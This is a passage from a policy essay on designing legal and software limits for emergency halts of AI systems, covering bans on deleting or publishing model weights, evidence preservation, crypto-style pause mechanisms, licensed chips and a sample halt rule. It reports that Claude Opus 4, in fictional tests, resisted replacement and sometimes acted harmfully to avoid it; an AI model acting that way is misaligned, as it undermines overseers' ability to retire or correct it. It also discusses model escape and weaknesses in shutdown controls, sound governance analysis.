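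These bans can also cause problems. The Venice Commission worries that a government could block a legitimate reform by declaring an emergency. Poland had the opposite problem in 2020, when a ban gave the government a reason not to declare one. Its constitution also forbids elections during extraordinary measures and for 90 days afterwards, and the incumbent, Andrzej Duda, was well ahead in the polls for the presidential election due on 10 May. The government decreed a "state of epidemic", which did not stop the vote as a constitutional emergency would have, according to LSE EUROPP (2020). Florczak-Wątor and Kuca note that an epidemic counts as a natural disaster under Polish law, so the government could have used one of the constitution's extraordinary measures.

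Inquirer's *Zero turnout as Poland holds bizarre ghost election* reports that the ruling party said the outbreak was not severe enough to declare an emergency, and hinted that multinational companies would claim huge sums in compensation if it did. Ruleoflaw.pl's *Presidential elections in Poland* describes a special law that gave ministers emergency powers without the declaration. The polling stations stayed closed on 10 May, and Duda won the election that summer.

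If the ban on irreversible actions applies only when officials use a particular label, they have a reason to avoid that label. The ban should therefore apply to any order that takes an AI system offline, including one under export-control law. Polish law shows that a freeze is not neutral, because postponing an election keeps incumbents in office longer.

### Whom the ban binds

#### The authority

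The broadest ban should apply to the authority that ordered the halt. An official who halted a harmless model would benefit if the evidence of that mistake disappeared, so no official should be able to delete weights, logs or other evidence, or order a company to delete them.

The ban should also prevent officials from forcing a company to publish a model's weights. Officials might want outside researchers to examine the model, but if the weights were published, anyone could download a copy and keep it. Officials can instead give named reviewers access and withdraw it when the review is over.

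Permanent transfers of assets, such as a forced sale of a company's chips, are easy to forbid, but bargains between the company and the government are harder to rule out. Anthropic may have made its June 2026 promises to the government freely, but a company that loses money every day will find it hard to refuse. One solution is to let any promise made during a halt lapse 60 days after the restart unless the company confirms it, with an exception for repairs that keep the system safe.

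Finally, the authority should not be able to expand its own powers. An American statute cannot stop Congress from changing the law during an emergency, but it can bind an official. For example, the yearly revision of the definitions in H.R. 9917 could happen during a halt and cover a system that the Secretary of Homeland Security previously had no authority to stop. A ban on expanding powers could delay the new definition's effect on that system until the dispute was over.

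#### The developer

The developer must not destroy records, including test results, internal messages and earlier versions of the model. Much of the danger comes from automatic deletion. If a company's software erases logs after 30 days, the evidence about the first night will be gone by day 30, so the halt order should suspend such schedules at once. Engineers should also copy the faulty model before they repair it, so that reviewers can test the original.

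A halted developer should not be able to publish the weights either. It might be tempted to, since a halt on its own servers would achieve very little once the weights were public.

Keeping records can harm people who have nothing to do with the dispute. In 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had erased. A halt order could reduce this harm by requiring records only from the period and functions under suspicion, and by sealing the logs so only reviewers can open them.

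#### Agents that are still running

Under graduated measures, some AI agents will keep working. Perez notes that an agent can liquidate an investment portfolio or erase a file system in a moment. During an emergency, the software around the agent should hold any irreversible payment, deletion or release in a queue until a person approves it. The wholesaler's agent could still read sales figures and draft orders, but an employee would have to send the money.

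Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model is meant to behave, says Claude should weigh how reversible a harm is. That judgement is a useful extra precaution, but it may be faulty in an agent under a halt order, so the queue should not depend on it.

Approval queues work only if they are short. If an agent takes 20 irreversible actions a day and each needs five minutes of checking, one employee can check them all in under two hours. A company with 1,200 such agents would need 2,000 hours of checking a day, or 250 full-time employees, and tired employees would soon approve everything. The company would have to switch off most of the agents or set a limit below which payments go through unchecked. That limit should apply to an agent's daily total as well as to each payment, because an agent could otherwise split one large payment into a hundred small ones.

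Delay can also do permanent harm. If a hospital's AI agent orders blood for an operation, holding the order overnight for approval may be worse than sending a mistaken one. The hospital should decide in advance which actions lapse if nobody approves them, and which go ahead after a few minutes unless someone objects.

### Grading acts by the cost of undoing them

Few acts are completely reversible or completely irreversible. A customer can dispute a card payment for months afterward, but a bank may not be able to recover a transfer once the recipient has moved the money. Nobody can reverse a payment in most cryptocurrencies. A useful ban has to grade acts by how long they take to undo and how much that costs. The entries below are rough estimates.

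| Act | Time to undo | Cost of undoing it | What does not come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending an agent's account | Minutes | Almost nothing | Work lost in the meantime |
| Cancelling the wholesaler's orders | Days | Ordering again, perhaps at a higher price | Sales lost to late deliveries |
| Moving all copies of the weights to offline storage | Hours or days | Staff time and secure transport | Work lost in the meantime |
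| Deleting the weights but keeping the training data and code | Months | A new training run | The original model, and with it the chance to test for the fault |
| Deleting the only logs | Never | | The evidence |
| Publishing the weights | Never | | Control over who uses the model |

The expected loss from acting mistakenly is the probability that the act is a mistake, multiplied by the sum of the cost of undoing it, the losses in the meantime and any permanent losses. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being safe and earns $10 million a day. If officials delete it and the developer needs $100 million and six months to train a replacement, the loss if the model was safe is about $1.9 billion, so the expected loss is about $1.3 billion. If officials instead move the weights offline, and restoring them takes two days and $1 million, the expected loss is about $15 million, roughly one-ninetieth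 as much.

The approval required can depend on how hard an action is to undo. One official could order anything that the company can undo within a few days at a small cost relative to its revenue. If an action would take weeks to undo, a second official from another office might also have to agree. Actions that would take months to undo, or that nobody can undo, would be banned.

Officials could get around a ban on irreversible actions by combining small steps. Suspending a company's accounts, freezing its money and barring its engineers from the building may each be reversible within a day, but after three months the engineers will have found other jobs. Whoever judges whether a new step is reversible should therefore consider it together with the ones already in force.

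### When deletion is better than storage

In the storage example, let f be the chance that thieves copy the model, or that it escapes, before the tests are finished. With probability 0.3 the model is dangerous, and the failure then costs 1,000. Storing the model is worth

7 − 0.3 × f × 1,000 = 7 − 300f.

Deleting it is worth 0, so storage is better only if f is below 7/300, or about 2.3%.

One in forty is uncomfortably low. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how often stored weights are stolen, but a determined government might well have a better chance than that of stealing them. If so, a ban without exceptions would be a mistake for a model like this one.

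The limit changes a great deal with the assumptions. If the model is safe with probability p and then worth V, and a dangerous one would cost L, storage is better when f is below pV/((1 − p)L). With V still at 10, the limits are:

| Chance that the model is safe | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 23% | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 0.9% |

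On the first night, nobody knows whether the chance of safety is 50% or 90%, and so whether the limit is 1% or 9%. But for many systems, the choice between storage and deletion doesn't depend on such details. If the chance of safety is 70% and the feared loss is below about 23, storage is better even if theft is certain. The wholesaler's agent can waste the firm's money but is of little use to a thief, so there is no case for deleting it in an emergency.

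How long it is worth waiting for tests also depends on the chance of a storage failure. If that chance is 0.1% a month, the total stays below the 2.3% limit for almost two years. At 1% a month, it passes the limit after a little more than two months, so tests that take longer are not worth waiting for.

Mistakes in the tests have the same effect as leaks. If the tests clear 1% of dangerous models and those models then escape, the value of storage falls from 7 to 4 even with perfect security, and the limit on f drops to about 1.3%. If the tests clear more than 2.3% of dangerous models, deleting the model is better than storing it and relying on them.

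Other considerations favour storage. A dangerous model can still be useful, for example to researchers building defences against similar models. If this use is worth 20, the limit on f rises to about 4.3%. Officials can also delete only the copies they can find. If thieves already have the weights, deleting the developer's copy doesn't stop them from using the model, and it leaves defenders without one to study. The comparison should therefore use the reduction in risk that deletion would achieve, which may be much smaller than f.

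The developer can also usually delete spare copies and keep one, which the ban should allow. To see how many to keep, suppose each copy has a 5% chance of accidental loss and adds a 0.1% chance of theft. If the model has an expected value of 7, keeping one copy carries an expected accidental loss of 0.35. A second copy in another place reduces that loss by about 0.33 but adds 0.3 in expected harm from theft, so a second copy is barely worth keeping and a third is not.

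### What an exception should require

The case for an exception is strongest when thieves are already inside the developer's network or the model is copying itself to other machines. A general fear of theft should not be enough, because it applies to every valuable model and would let officials delete any of them. The official should have to show three things:

- There is specific evidence that someone is about to take the weights, or that the model is about to escape.
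- Deletion would remove most of the danger, because officials know where the other copies are.
- No reversible step would work in time.

The last condition will usually be the hardest to meet, because staff can disconnect a storage system from the network in minutes. They can also encrypt the weights and keep the key elsewhere, which protects against a thief who gets only the file. An exception is justified when the thief may get the key too, or when encrypting the weights would take longer than the theft.

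Deleting a model that is under attack should not require a very large majority, even though deletion is permanent. Hastings-Woodhouse demands such a majority for steps that might let a model escape. If the chance of theft is 50%, the expected loss in the example is 150 if the model is kept and 7 if it is deleted. If the chance is really 0.1%, deleting the model unnecessarily adds about 6.7 to the expected loss. Wrongly refusing to delete can therefore do more than twenty times as much harm as wrongly deleting, though the official who asks for permission may be exaggerating the danger.

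Speed matters more than the number of votes. With a 10% chance of theft every hour, each hour's delay initially adds about 30 to the expected loss, more than four times the model's average value. If a panel needed a day to meet, there would be a 92% chance that the thieves had already finished. A better rule would require two signatures within an hour, one from the official and one from a judge on call, after a telephone call with the developer's head of security. The judge would not need expertise in AI to ask whether anyone had tried unplugging the storage.

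Slower safeguards can follow the deletion. The official should have to keep the logs and test results even if the weights are gone, and an independent inquiry should start automatically. If the inquiry finds that the evidence was false or that a reversible step would have worked, the government should compensate the owner. Knowing this, officials may check the evidence and the reversible alternatives more carefully before they ask for a deletion.

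The ban on the authority's other permanent acts doesn't seem to need an exception, because it is hard to imagine an emergency that officials could end only by publishing a model's weights or permanently widening their own powers.

### When waiting does the permanent harm

A halt can be undone only for a while. If a company has $600 million in cash and loses $10 million a day during a halt, it runs out of money on day 60. The weights may survive the bankruptcy, but the engineers who could have repaired the model will have left. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it is meant to prevent, and gives the example of equipment with only one use, such as fishing boats.

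The argument from option value can therefore favour ending a halt. To apply it fairly, each order should state which losses will become permanent if the halt continues, and roughly when. A regulator who knows the company will fail on day 60 can let part of the service restart on day 40, or arrange a loan.

Compensation also helps, since money can make up for a company's lost revenue even if it cannot restore the lost time. Poland's constitution allows for a law to compensate people for property they lose through emergency restrictions. But the Polish ruling party's hint in 2020 suggests that a government may avoid declaring a justified emergency because of the cost of compensation. Paying only when a review finds that the halt was unnecessary would reduce this risk.

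If hospitals depend on a model to spot strokes and a halt delays treatment, some of the harm will be permanent within hours, and no payment can bring back a patient who dies. A ban on irreversible actions would miss this harm if it covered only what officials do and not what their orders prevent others from doing. H.R. 9917, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, partly addresses the problem. It directs the Secretary to consider whether shutdown measures could disrupt critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what companies must be able to stop, but does not repeat that instruction for when the Secretary issues an order.

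Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, and it happens before the emergency. Once thousands of people have downloaded the model, a halt can stop the developer's own service but not the downloaded copies, and deleting the developer's copy would be pointless. The choice can be kept open only before publication, so a developer that is already investigating a serious fault should have to delay the release.

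A shutdown can also destroy evidence by accident. When a computer loses power, it loses whatever was only in its working memory, which may include the instructions an agent was following. A log that it was still writing may also be unreadable. For this reason, investigators of ordinary computer break-ins often copy the memory before shutting the computer down. With a harmful agent, the operator should disconnect the computer from the network, copy the memory and only then cut the power. If the agent controls a machine that is about to injure someone, the operator should cut the power immediately and accept the loss of evidence.

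### Keeping weights and deleting them in practice

H.R. 9917 would require a company under a halt order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did) "as soon as practicable". This would probably also prevent the Secretary from ordering the company to delete them, since it could not obey both orders. The bill has no exception for a theft in progress, so a company that deleted its weights to keep them from a foreign army would break the law.

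The duty applies only to the company, and it leaves out much of what a reviewer would need. The wholesaler's agent consists of a model, a purchasing program, standing instructions and connections to suppliers, so nobody could reproduce what it did on the night of the fault from the model's weights alone.

The penalty may also be too weak. The bill allows a fine of up to $20 million for each day of a violation, but deleting a file takes only a moment. A court might decide that the violation continues for as long as the file is missing, or that it lasted one day. If it lasted one day, a company facing billions of dollars in claims could find it cheaper to destroy the evidence and pay the fine. A fixed penalty for destroying evidence, based on the company's revenue, would not depend on how long the violation lasted.

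Anthropic already keeps model weights voluntarily. It promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve every publicly released model, and every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic describes preservation as cheap. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk, and most of the expense is in guarding that disk.

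Anthropic promises to store retired models rather than delete them partly because of how Claude Opus 4 behaved in fictional tests, where it argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes behaved harmfully when the test left it no other way to avoid replacement. A model that expects to be stored may have less reason to resist a halt than one that expects to be deleted, in which case a ban on deletion would make halts easier to carry out. Anthropic cites no test of whether its promise has this effect. It also gives reasons unrelated to emergencies, including research on old models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

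The promise would be a poor substitute for a legal duty. It ends if the company fails, and a long halt might cause that. It also does not cover models that Anthropic tested but never put to significant use. These could include a model that alarmed its testers, which is the kind a regulator would most want to examine.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by contrast, has ordered companies to delete models. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, it first did so in 2019, in the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. Mintz (2024) reports that in a 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition, the FTC demanded that the company delete the photos and any model derived even partly from them.

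These orders come at the end of a case. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum followed an investigation and a draft complaint, and the FTC then took public comments for 30 days. No court had established the facts, and Everalbum neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations. But it had agreed to the remedy and given up its right to challenge it, so nobody was likely to need the models to settle a dispute between Everalbum and the FTC.

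Even then, the order protected evidence. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models, but could keep anything that a court, another agency or the rules on evidence required it to keep. It had to list what it kept and why. Once the duty to keep the material ended, it had 30 days to delete it and confirm under oath that it had done so. A law on AI halts could copy this arrangement. It would suit a model trained on people's private photos, because those people have good reason to want the model deleted, but a reviewer may still need it for a few months.

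The FTC now seems less inclined to require deletion. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The FTC's settlement the same day with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, required no deletion. Clarifai deleted the three million photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them, according to CNA's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*.

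Clarifai was free to make that deletion because the case had been settled. During a halt, the same deletion would leave reviewers with nothing to test, even if the company meant well. The duty to preserve should therefore last until the review is finished and the time for appeals has run out. H.R. 9917 sets no end date, so a company might have to guard a dangerous model indefinitely. If the chance of theft were 1% each year, the chance of theft within ten years would be almost 10%.

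## Building the limits into software and chips

Expiry dates, voting thresholds and bans depend on people obeying them. The SEC, for example, issued 37 trading suspensions in a row despite its ten-day limit. Software can enforce some limits immediately, because a program can reject any command that breaks them.

### Pauses that end by themselves

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep together, so that no single owner can alter it. A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written and often controls other people's money.

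A thief who finds a flaw in a smart contract can empty it in minutes, and the owners rarely get the money back, so many contracts have an emergency pause. The groups that run them are often DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), which make decisions by a vote of everyone who holds their digital token. Because a vote takes days, they let a small committee start the pause.

Lido, a service that pays people rewards for depositing ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, built a pause called GateSeal. Lido's *GateSeal* and Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describe how it works:

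1. The DAO decides in advance which contracts the committee can pause and for how long, up to 14 days. It chose 11 days for withdrawals.
2. In an emergency, three of the six committee members sign the command. They share a *multi-signature* account, which acts only when a set number of its key holders sign.
3. Each paused contract stores the time at which it will resume. Once that time has passed, it works again without anyone having to act.
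4. The GateSeal stops working after one use, or after a year at most if nobody uses it. The DAO must then vote to install another.

A dishonest committee could therefore block withdrawals for two weeks at most. The DAO has more power. Its decisions take longer when depositors object to its plans, and during such a dispute it can extend a temporary pause until it votes to lift the pause.

Optimism, a network that processes transactions and settles them on Ethereum, allows a longer pause. It blocks withdrawals so that an attacker cannot take money out, and it ends after 7,884,000 seconds, or about three months, according to Optimism's *Superchain Configuration*. Both the "Guardian", which is a security council, and its deputy can start a pause, but the deputy cannot lift it or restart the clock. Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements* notes that someone could pause one chain first and then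 all the chains shortly before that pause ran out, for a total of six months. The SEC used a similar method, but Optimism's code allows it only once.

However, the specification lets the Guardian restart the clock any number of times during a pause, so the expiry date constrains the deputy but not the council.

None of these pauses becomes harder to renew over time, though a programmer could add that rule in a few lines of code. For example, if a program controlled the passwords of the wholesaler's purchasing agent, it could require two of five keys for the first extension of a halt, three for the second and four for the third.

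### When the power to pause expires

The exchange Balancer put expiry dates on both the pause and the power to impose it. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* says that anyone with the authority could pause the second version of its software during its first three months. After that nobody could, and the system became "unstoppable", so users would not have to trust the people who ran it.

The security firm Trail of Bits found a rounding error in some Balancer pools in October 2021 but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it, according to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). On 3 November 2025, attackers used the same error in other pools to take more than $100 million across nine networks. Balancer said many of the affected pools were "outside the pause window", according to FXStreet (2025).

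The Block's *Balancer confirms exploit after previous warning of a vulnerability* describes an earlier attack on Balancer, about a week after the team disclosed a flaw. The team still could not pause the affected pools. Balancer concluded that it could have prevented every loss if all those pools had allowed pausing, and it gave its next type of pool, version 6, a four-year pause window.

The 2025 attack was therefore close to an experiment, because only some of the vulnerable pools could be paused. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that an automatic monitoring system had reacted on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that a minute later every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause was frozen. According to ForkLog, the main losses were in the version 5 pools, whose pause window had closed. The comparison is imperfect because the two types may have held different amounts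 and the attackers may have chosen the older pools first. About two hours into the attack, the operators of Berachain, one of the affected networks, halted the entire network because they had no narrower pause available.

A law on AI should put an expiry date on each halt order but not on the power to issue one, because a model can run safely for three months and still have a flaw that someone discovers in its third year.

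Lido has also stopped using GateSeals, devices that expire. Nobody triggered one in three years, but each had to be replaced every year, which meant checking new code and holding two votes. Lido intended this as an "inconvenience bomb" to push the DAO towards a permanent solution. In *CircuitBreaker*, Lido's 2026 proposal for that solution, one supporter worried about a gap between one GateSeal expiring and the next starting.

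Lido's permanent replacement lets a committee pause each contract once, after which the DAO must reappoint the committee. The committee must also send a signal, called a heartbeat, at least once a year, or it loses its power until the DAO restores it. The pause lasts 21 days, which covers a week to analyse the problem, two five-day votes (in case turnout in the first is too low) and a four-day waiting period.

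Officials with the power to halt AI systems could have a similar duty to prove every year that they can do it. In a June 2024 drill, Lido's committee assembled and completed a simulated pause in 25 minutes, according to Four Pillars. A regulator that has never practiced might discover during an emergency that it has the wrong telephone number for the developer.

Renewals of a power can also become longer. Compound, a lending service, has a "proposal guardian" that can cancel malicious votes. Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) records that the role lapsed on 17 February 2025 and that nobody proposed a renewal until 26 March. That renewal lasted about six months, and after the role lapsed again in September, Compound renewed it for a year. The next extension, in Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026),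 ran to February 2030. A longer term was sensible after two gaps, but nobody now has to reconsider the guardian's power for four years.

### Bans by leaving out a function

A programmer can ban an action by not writing the function that performs it. Lido's committee can pause withdrawals but cannot take the money, because its program has no command for moving funds.

Compound used this method in 2019 to protect its users' ability to withdraw their money. It had begun to delay changes to its software by at least two days, so that users who disliked a change could leave first. It also created a "pause guardian" who could act instantly against an attack. OpenZeppelin (2019), which audited the code, reported that the guardian could stop new loans and deposits but could not stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing. Compound also removed the guardian's ability to lift a pause. OpenZeppelin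 still warned that a guardian who was also a failing borrower could profit by pausing the forced sale of borrowers' collateral.

Compound III, the next major version, dropped the protection. Its guardian can pause withdrawals and can lift a pause as well as start one, according to Compound's *Governance*. The pause has no time limit. Compound used it in early November 2025, when a token's market price fell to $0.86 but Compound's system still valued it at $1.06. The gap could have let people borrow more than their collateral was worth. The Defiant reports that the halt blocked new loans and withdrawals but allowed repayments. Compound III uses one function for both borrowing and withdrawing, so it could not stop borrowing without also stopping withdrawals. Anthropic had the same difficulty in June 2026, when it could not block foreign users without blocking everyone.

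Deletion is the most useful function to disable when an AI model is halted. Amazon's cloud storage has a setting that prevents anyone, including the account's owner, from deleting a file before a chosen date. A halt order could require this setting for the model's weights and logs. The owner can still delete the files by closing the account, so someone else should control the account until the review is over.

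### Who can rewrite the program

Arbitrum, another network that settles on Ethereum, has a Security Council of twelve elected members who can replace the network's software. Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires nine of them to sign any change, emergency or routine. Routine changes once needed only seven signatures, according to ChainSecurity's audit of the new rule, *Security Council AIP*. The two kinds of change now differ only in timing, since an emergency change takes effect immediately and a routine one must wait at least eleven days plus a period for technical challenges. A software change that goes through an ordinary vote of the token holders takes at least 42 days.

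Arbitrum requires more signatures than Lido because its council can do far more. Suppose each key holder has a 20% chance of being unreachable on a given night. Lido's committee could reach the three of six signers it needs 98% of the time, while Arbitrum's council could reach its nine of twelve only about 79% of the time. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each key, independently of the others, the thief would get three of six about once in 450 attempts and nine of twelve less than once in a billion. A low threshold is enough for a two-week pause, but a power to rewrite everything needs a high one, even though too few members will be reachable in some emergencies.

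The council used its power in April 2026, after a thief stole ether from KelpDAO, another cryptocurrency service, and left some of it on Arbitrum. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council did three things in a single step:

- It replaced a contract that carries messages between Ethereum and Arbitrum with a version that could send a message in someone else's name.
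- It sent a transfer in the thief's name, which moved about 30,766 ether to an address from which only Arbitrum's governance can release it.
- It put the original contract back.

The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the ether was worth more than $71 million and that Arbitrum said it had acted with input from law enforcement. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* calls the decision "surprising and perhaps controversial", because the council moved the funds without the thief's private key, which is normally the only way to move them.

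Most people who replied to the announcement supported the freeze, but several asked what would stop the council from doing the same in a less clear case. Arbitrum's constitution limits emergency action to a "true security emergency" and requires a public report afterwards. The software checks only that nine people have signed. If those nine agreed to treat a critic of Arbitrum as an emergency, only their own consciences, the courts or a later vote could stop them.

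### Chips that need a licence to keep running

Unlike a paused contract, which restarts when the pause expires, an AI chip with an operating licence stops unless someone renews the licence.

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described chips that need a current licence to run at full speed. A regulator or manufacturer would sign each licence with a secret key. A security module on the chip would check the signature, and would block or slow the chip's work if the licence had expired. Much of the technology already exists, since phones use similar modules to reject unauthorised software. But phone security mostly protects the owner from outsiders, whereas the chip's module would have to withstand attacks by the owner, who may have a laboratory and months to break it.

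James Petrie argued in a 2024 paper that manufacturers might add a basic form of offline licensing to some existing chips within about a year by updating the chips' built-in software. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, had the necessary security features. An owner could still physically attack the hardware, though doing this reliably on thousands of chips might be difficult and expensive.

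The *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* papers (Petrie, Aarne and others, 2025) propose restricting particular uses of an AI chip rather than only switching it on or off. A separate processor would sit next to the chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitor what the chip does. It could, for example, let a company run existing models but prevent it from training one above an agreed size. The processor's design would be public so that rival countries could inspect it, and they could change the rules by jointly signing an update.

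As of late 2026, no AI chip on sale seems to need a regulator's licence to keep running, though related products exist. Nvidia sells software for sharing its chips among several users that loses performance if it cannot renew its licence. In December 2025 the company was also reported to have built optional software that can help locate a chip. Neither would stop an owner determined to keep a chip running.

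Licences would also miss the chips already in use. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, three quarters of the stock would have it after two years. The remaining quarter would be as large as the entire stock at the start.

Even with full coverage, refusing a licence would be a crude way to halt one model. It would stop everything else on the same chips, and the developer could move the model to other chips that still had valid licences. Refusing licences would make more sense against a company that disobeys a halt order, or for the worldwide halt that Barnett and Scher propose.

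### Keys, clocks, servers and a single supplier

If a regulator had only one signing key, losing it would stop every licensed chip when its current licence ran out, and a thief who copied it could sign licences forever. Splitting the power among several key holders protects against both, but it also lets a minority block licences. If renewal needed nine signatures out of twelve, any four holders could shut down the chips by not signing, even if the system running on them was safe. With a halt, a minority that blocks renewal can instead put a dangerous system back into service.

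On a blockchain, clock errors matter only for rules that need accuracy to within a minute or so. But a chip in a locked data centre has no outside source for the date, and its owner may try to hold back its clock. A licence could instead permit a fixed amount of computing, which the chip would count. But an owner who saw a halt coming could then ration that computing, so that an allowance meant for 14 days at full speed would last 28 days at half speed.

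A chip also cannot distinguish a regulator's refusal from a broken licence server, because in both cases no licence arrives. Suppose licences last 14 days and each chip renews its licence when seven days remain. An outage of up to a week then stops no chips. But if the regulator refuses to renew, every chip will run for at least another week and some for almost two. With two-day licences renewed when one day remains, a refusal takes effect within two days, but an outage of just over a day will begin to shut down chips, including any that hospitals depend on.

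The regulator can avoid part of this problem by sending a signed stop order to chips that are connected to the internet and relying on expiring licences to stop those whose owners have disconnected them. It could then issue long licences. A second licence server, run by another organisation in another place, would make outages rarer.

Dependence on one manufacturer is harder to fix. Nvidia makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a stolen key, a faulty update or pressure from the US government could stop much of the world's AI at once if Nvidia signed all the licences. Other countries would have good reason not to buy such chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them and argued that kill switches in chips would help hackers. A public design that several manufacturers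 could use would reduce this dependence, but only if customers could check that the chips they received matched it.

### Dividing the work between code and law

Persuasion cannot extend a time limit that software enforces. Optimism's deputy cannot prolong a pause by arguing for it, whereas the US Department of Energy has seven times ordered the Campbell coal plant to stay available.

But a program can only check what its designers thought to include. In November 2025, everyone at Balancer agreed there was an emergency, but the older pools still could not be paused. A judge facing an expired law might have found another that applied. A program also cannot tell whether a model is dangerous or whether its developer has repaired it; it can only record that someone with a key says so. Perez describes stopping as a legal and institutional practice rather than a switch, and the people who hold the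 keys are part of that practice.

The law should therefore specify who holds the keys and what evidence they need, and software can count the days and the signatures. This doesn't require a blockchain, but the developer must not be able to change the software alone. A program could hold the passwords of the wholesaler's agent and suspend them for 14 days on one official's signature. An extension would need a second signature from another office. A judge would also have a key, for cases that the designers did not foresee.

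The rules for updating that program matter as much as the program. Lido's DAO can set the length of a pause anywhere from 5 to 60 days, but changing those bounds requires replacing the contract. For AI halts, an update that allowed longer halts or fewer signatures could take effect only after every halt then in force had ended. Officials could still fix ordinary bugs in the meantime if someone outside their office confirmed that the fix did not change the limits.

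Lido's contracts resume when a pause expires, whether or not anyone has repaired them. The wholesaler's program should instead keep the passwords locked after day 14 until an inspector signs a statement that the restart conditions are met. If the inspector does not reply in time, the judge's key could release the passwords.

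## Trying a complete design on four emergencies

The clauses of a halt power affect one another. For example, a high voting threshold is much riskier if the system restarts whenever a vote fails. The rule below combines the limits so that a drafter can test them together on four invented emergencies. The rule is an illustration, and other numbers would be just as reasonable.

### An illustrative rule

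1. One named official may halt an AI system for up to 72 hours, in a signed order that states the danger and the evidence for it.
2. A standing panel of 20 judges and technical experts may extend the order to day 14 by a majority of all its members (11 votes).
3. The panel may then renew the order for 21 days at a time. The first of these renewals needs 60% of the members (12 votes), and every later one needs 70% (14 votes).
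4. The third renewal, counting the extension to day 14 as the first, starts an outside review. The reviewers have 21 days to confirm, narrow or end the halt.
5. By day 3 the official must list the restart conditions, each of which must be something the operator can do. The official may add more only while the order is in force, and only on new evidence.
6. An operator that swears it has met the conditions may restart five days later, even if the order has not expired, unless a judge finds its evidence inadequate.
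7. The conditions outlast the order. Once the order has expired, the operator can ask a judge to remove any condition that the official cannot support with evidence, and the judge has five days to decide.
8. The operator must preserve the weights and logs and let the panel and the reviewers test the system.
9. Until the system may restart, nobody may delete the weights or logs, publish the weights or take any other irreversible step. The official and a judge on call may together permit deletion of the weights if someone is about to steal them or the model is about to escape, deletion would remove most of the danger, and no reversible step would work in time.
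10. A new order on the same facts counts as a renewal, whichever law the official uses.

In all four cases the halt costs the company $10 million a day. The 21-day period is close to the 19 days that the interval formula gave for a halt of that cost when there is some risk of a mistaken restart.

The nearest published equivalent is a proposal for city infrastructure, *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025). It would let an engineer pause an automated traffic, heating or power system for four hours, a city official for 72 hours, and a board with community members for 30 days. During a pause, the city would switch to a simpler method it has already tested. In a simulation of traffic signals, the simpler method cut the median pedestrian's wait from 90 to 56 seconds and delayed the average vehicle by six seconds. The illustrative rule has no such fallback, which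 matters in the second case below.

### A false alarm

**Day 0.** An official learns that a widely used model has explained how to break into a water company's control software, and halts it.

**Day 2.** The panel's testers put the same questions to four older models, and three of them give the same answer.

On day 3, only five of the 20 members vote to extend the order, so it expires. The official withdraws the one restart condition, and the model is back in service the same day. The halt has cost $30 million.

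The testers could work this quickly because the order described the evidence. By contrast, Anthropic said in June 2026 that the government's letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

The rule works less well if the official is too embarrassed to withdraw the condition. The company then has to ask a judge to remove it, which could keep the model off until day 8 and raise the cost to $80 million.

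Some losses also continue after the restart, and nothing in the rule compensates the company. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that such government actions could seriously harm its reputation whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). When the government lifted the June order, the forecasting company FutureSearch updated its pessimistic forecasts for Anthropic and estimated that only half to three quarters of the damage had been undone. This is one forecaster's model, but it suggests that $30 million is too low.

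### A flaw that takes three weeks to repair

**Day 0.** After an update, a bookkeeping agent used by thousands of firms starts erasing their backup files. The official halts it.

**Day 3.** The official sets one condition: the software around the agent must block every deletion until a person approves it. The panel extends the order by 18 votes.

**Day 14.** The company is still working on the repair, and 16 members vote to renew the order until day 35.

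**Day 21.** The company swears that it has finished. The regulator tests the new control and raises no objection.

**Day 26.** The agent restarts. The halt has cost $260 million, including $50 million for the last five days. The rule could save most of that $50 million by letting the official accept a repair as soon as the tests are done.

Three weeks may be optimistic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that Anthropic delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. If the bookkeeping repair took 40 days, the panel would have to renew the order a third time on day 35, which would start an outside review. The agent would restart on day 45, possibly before the reviewers had finished.

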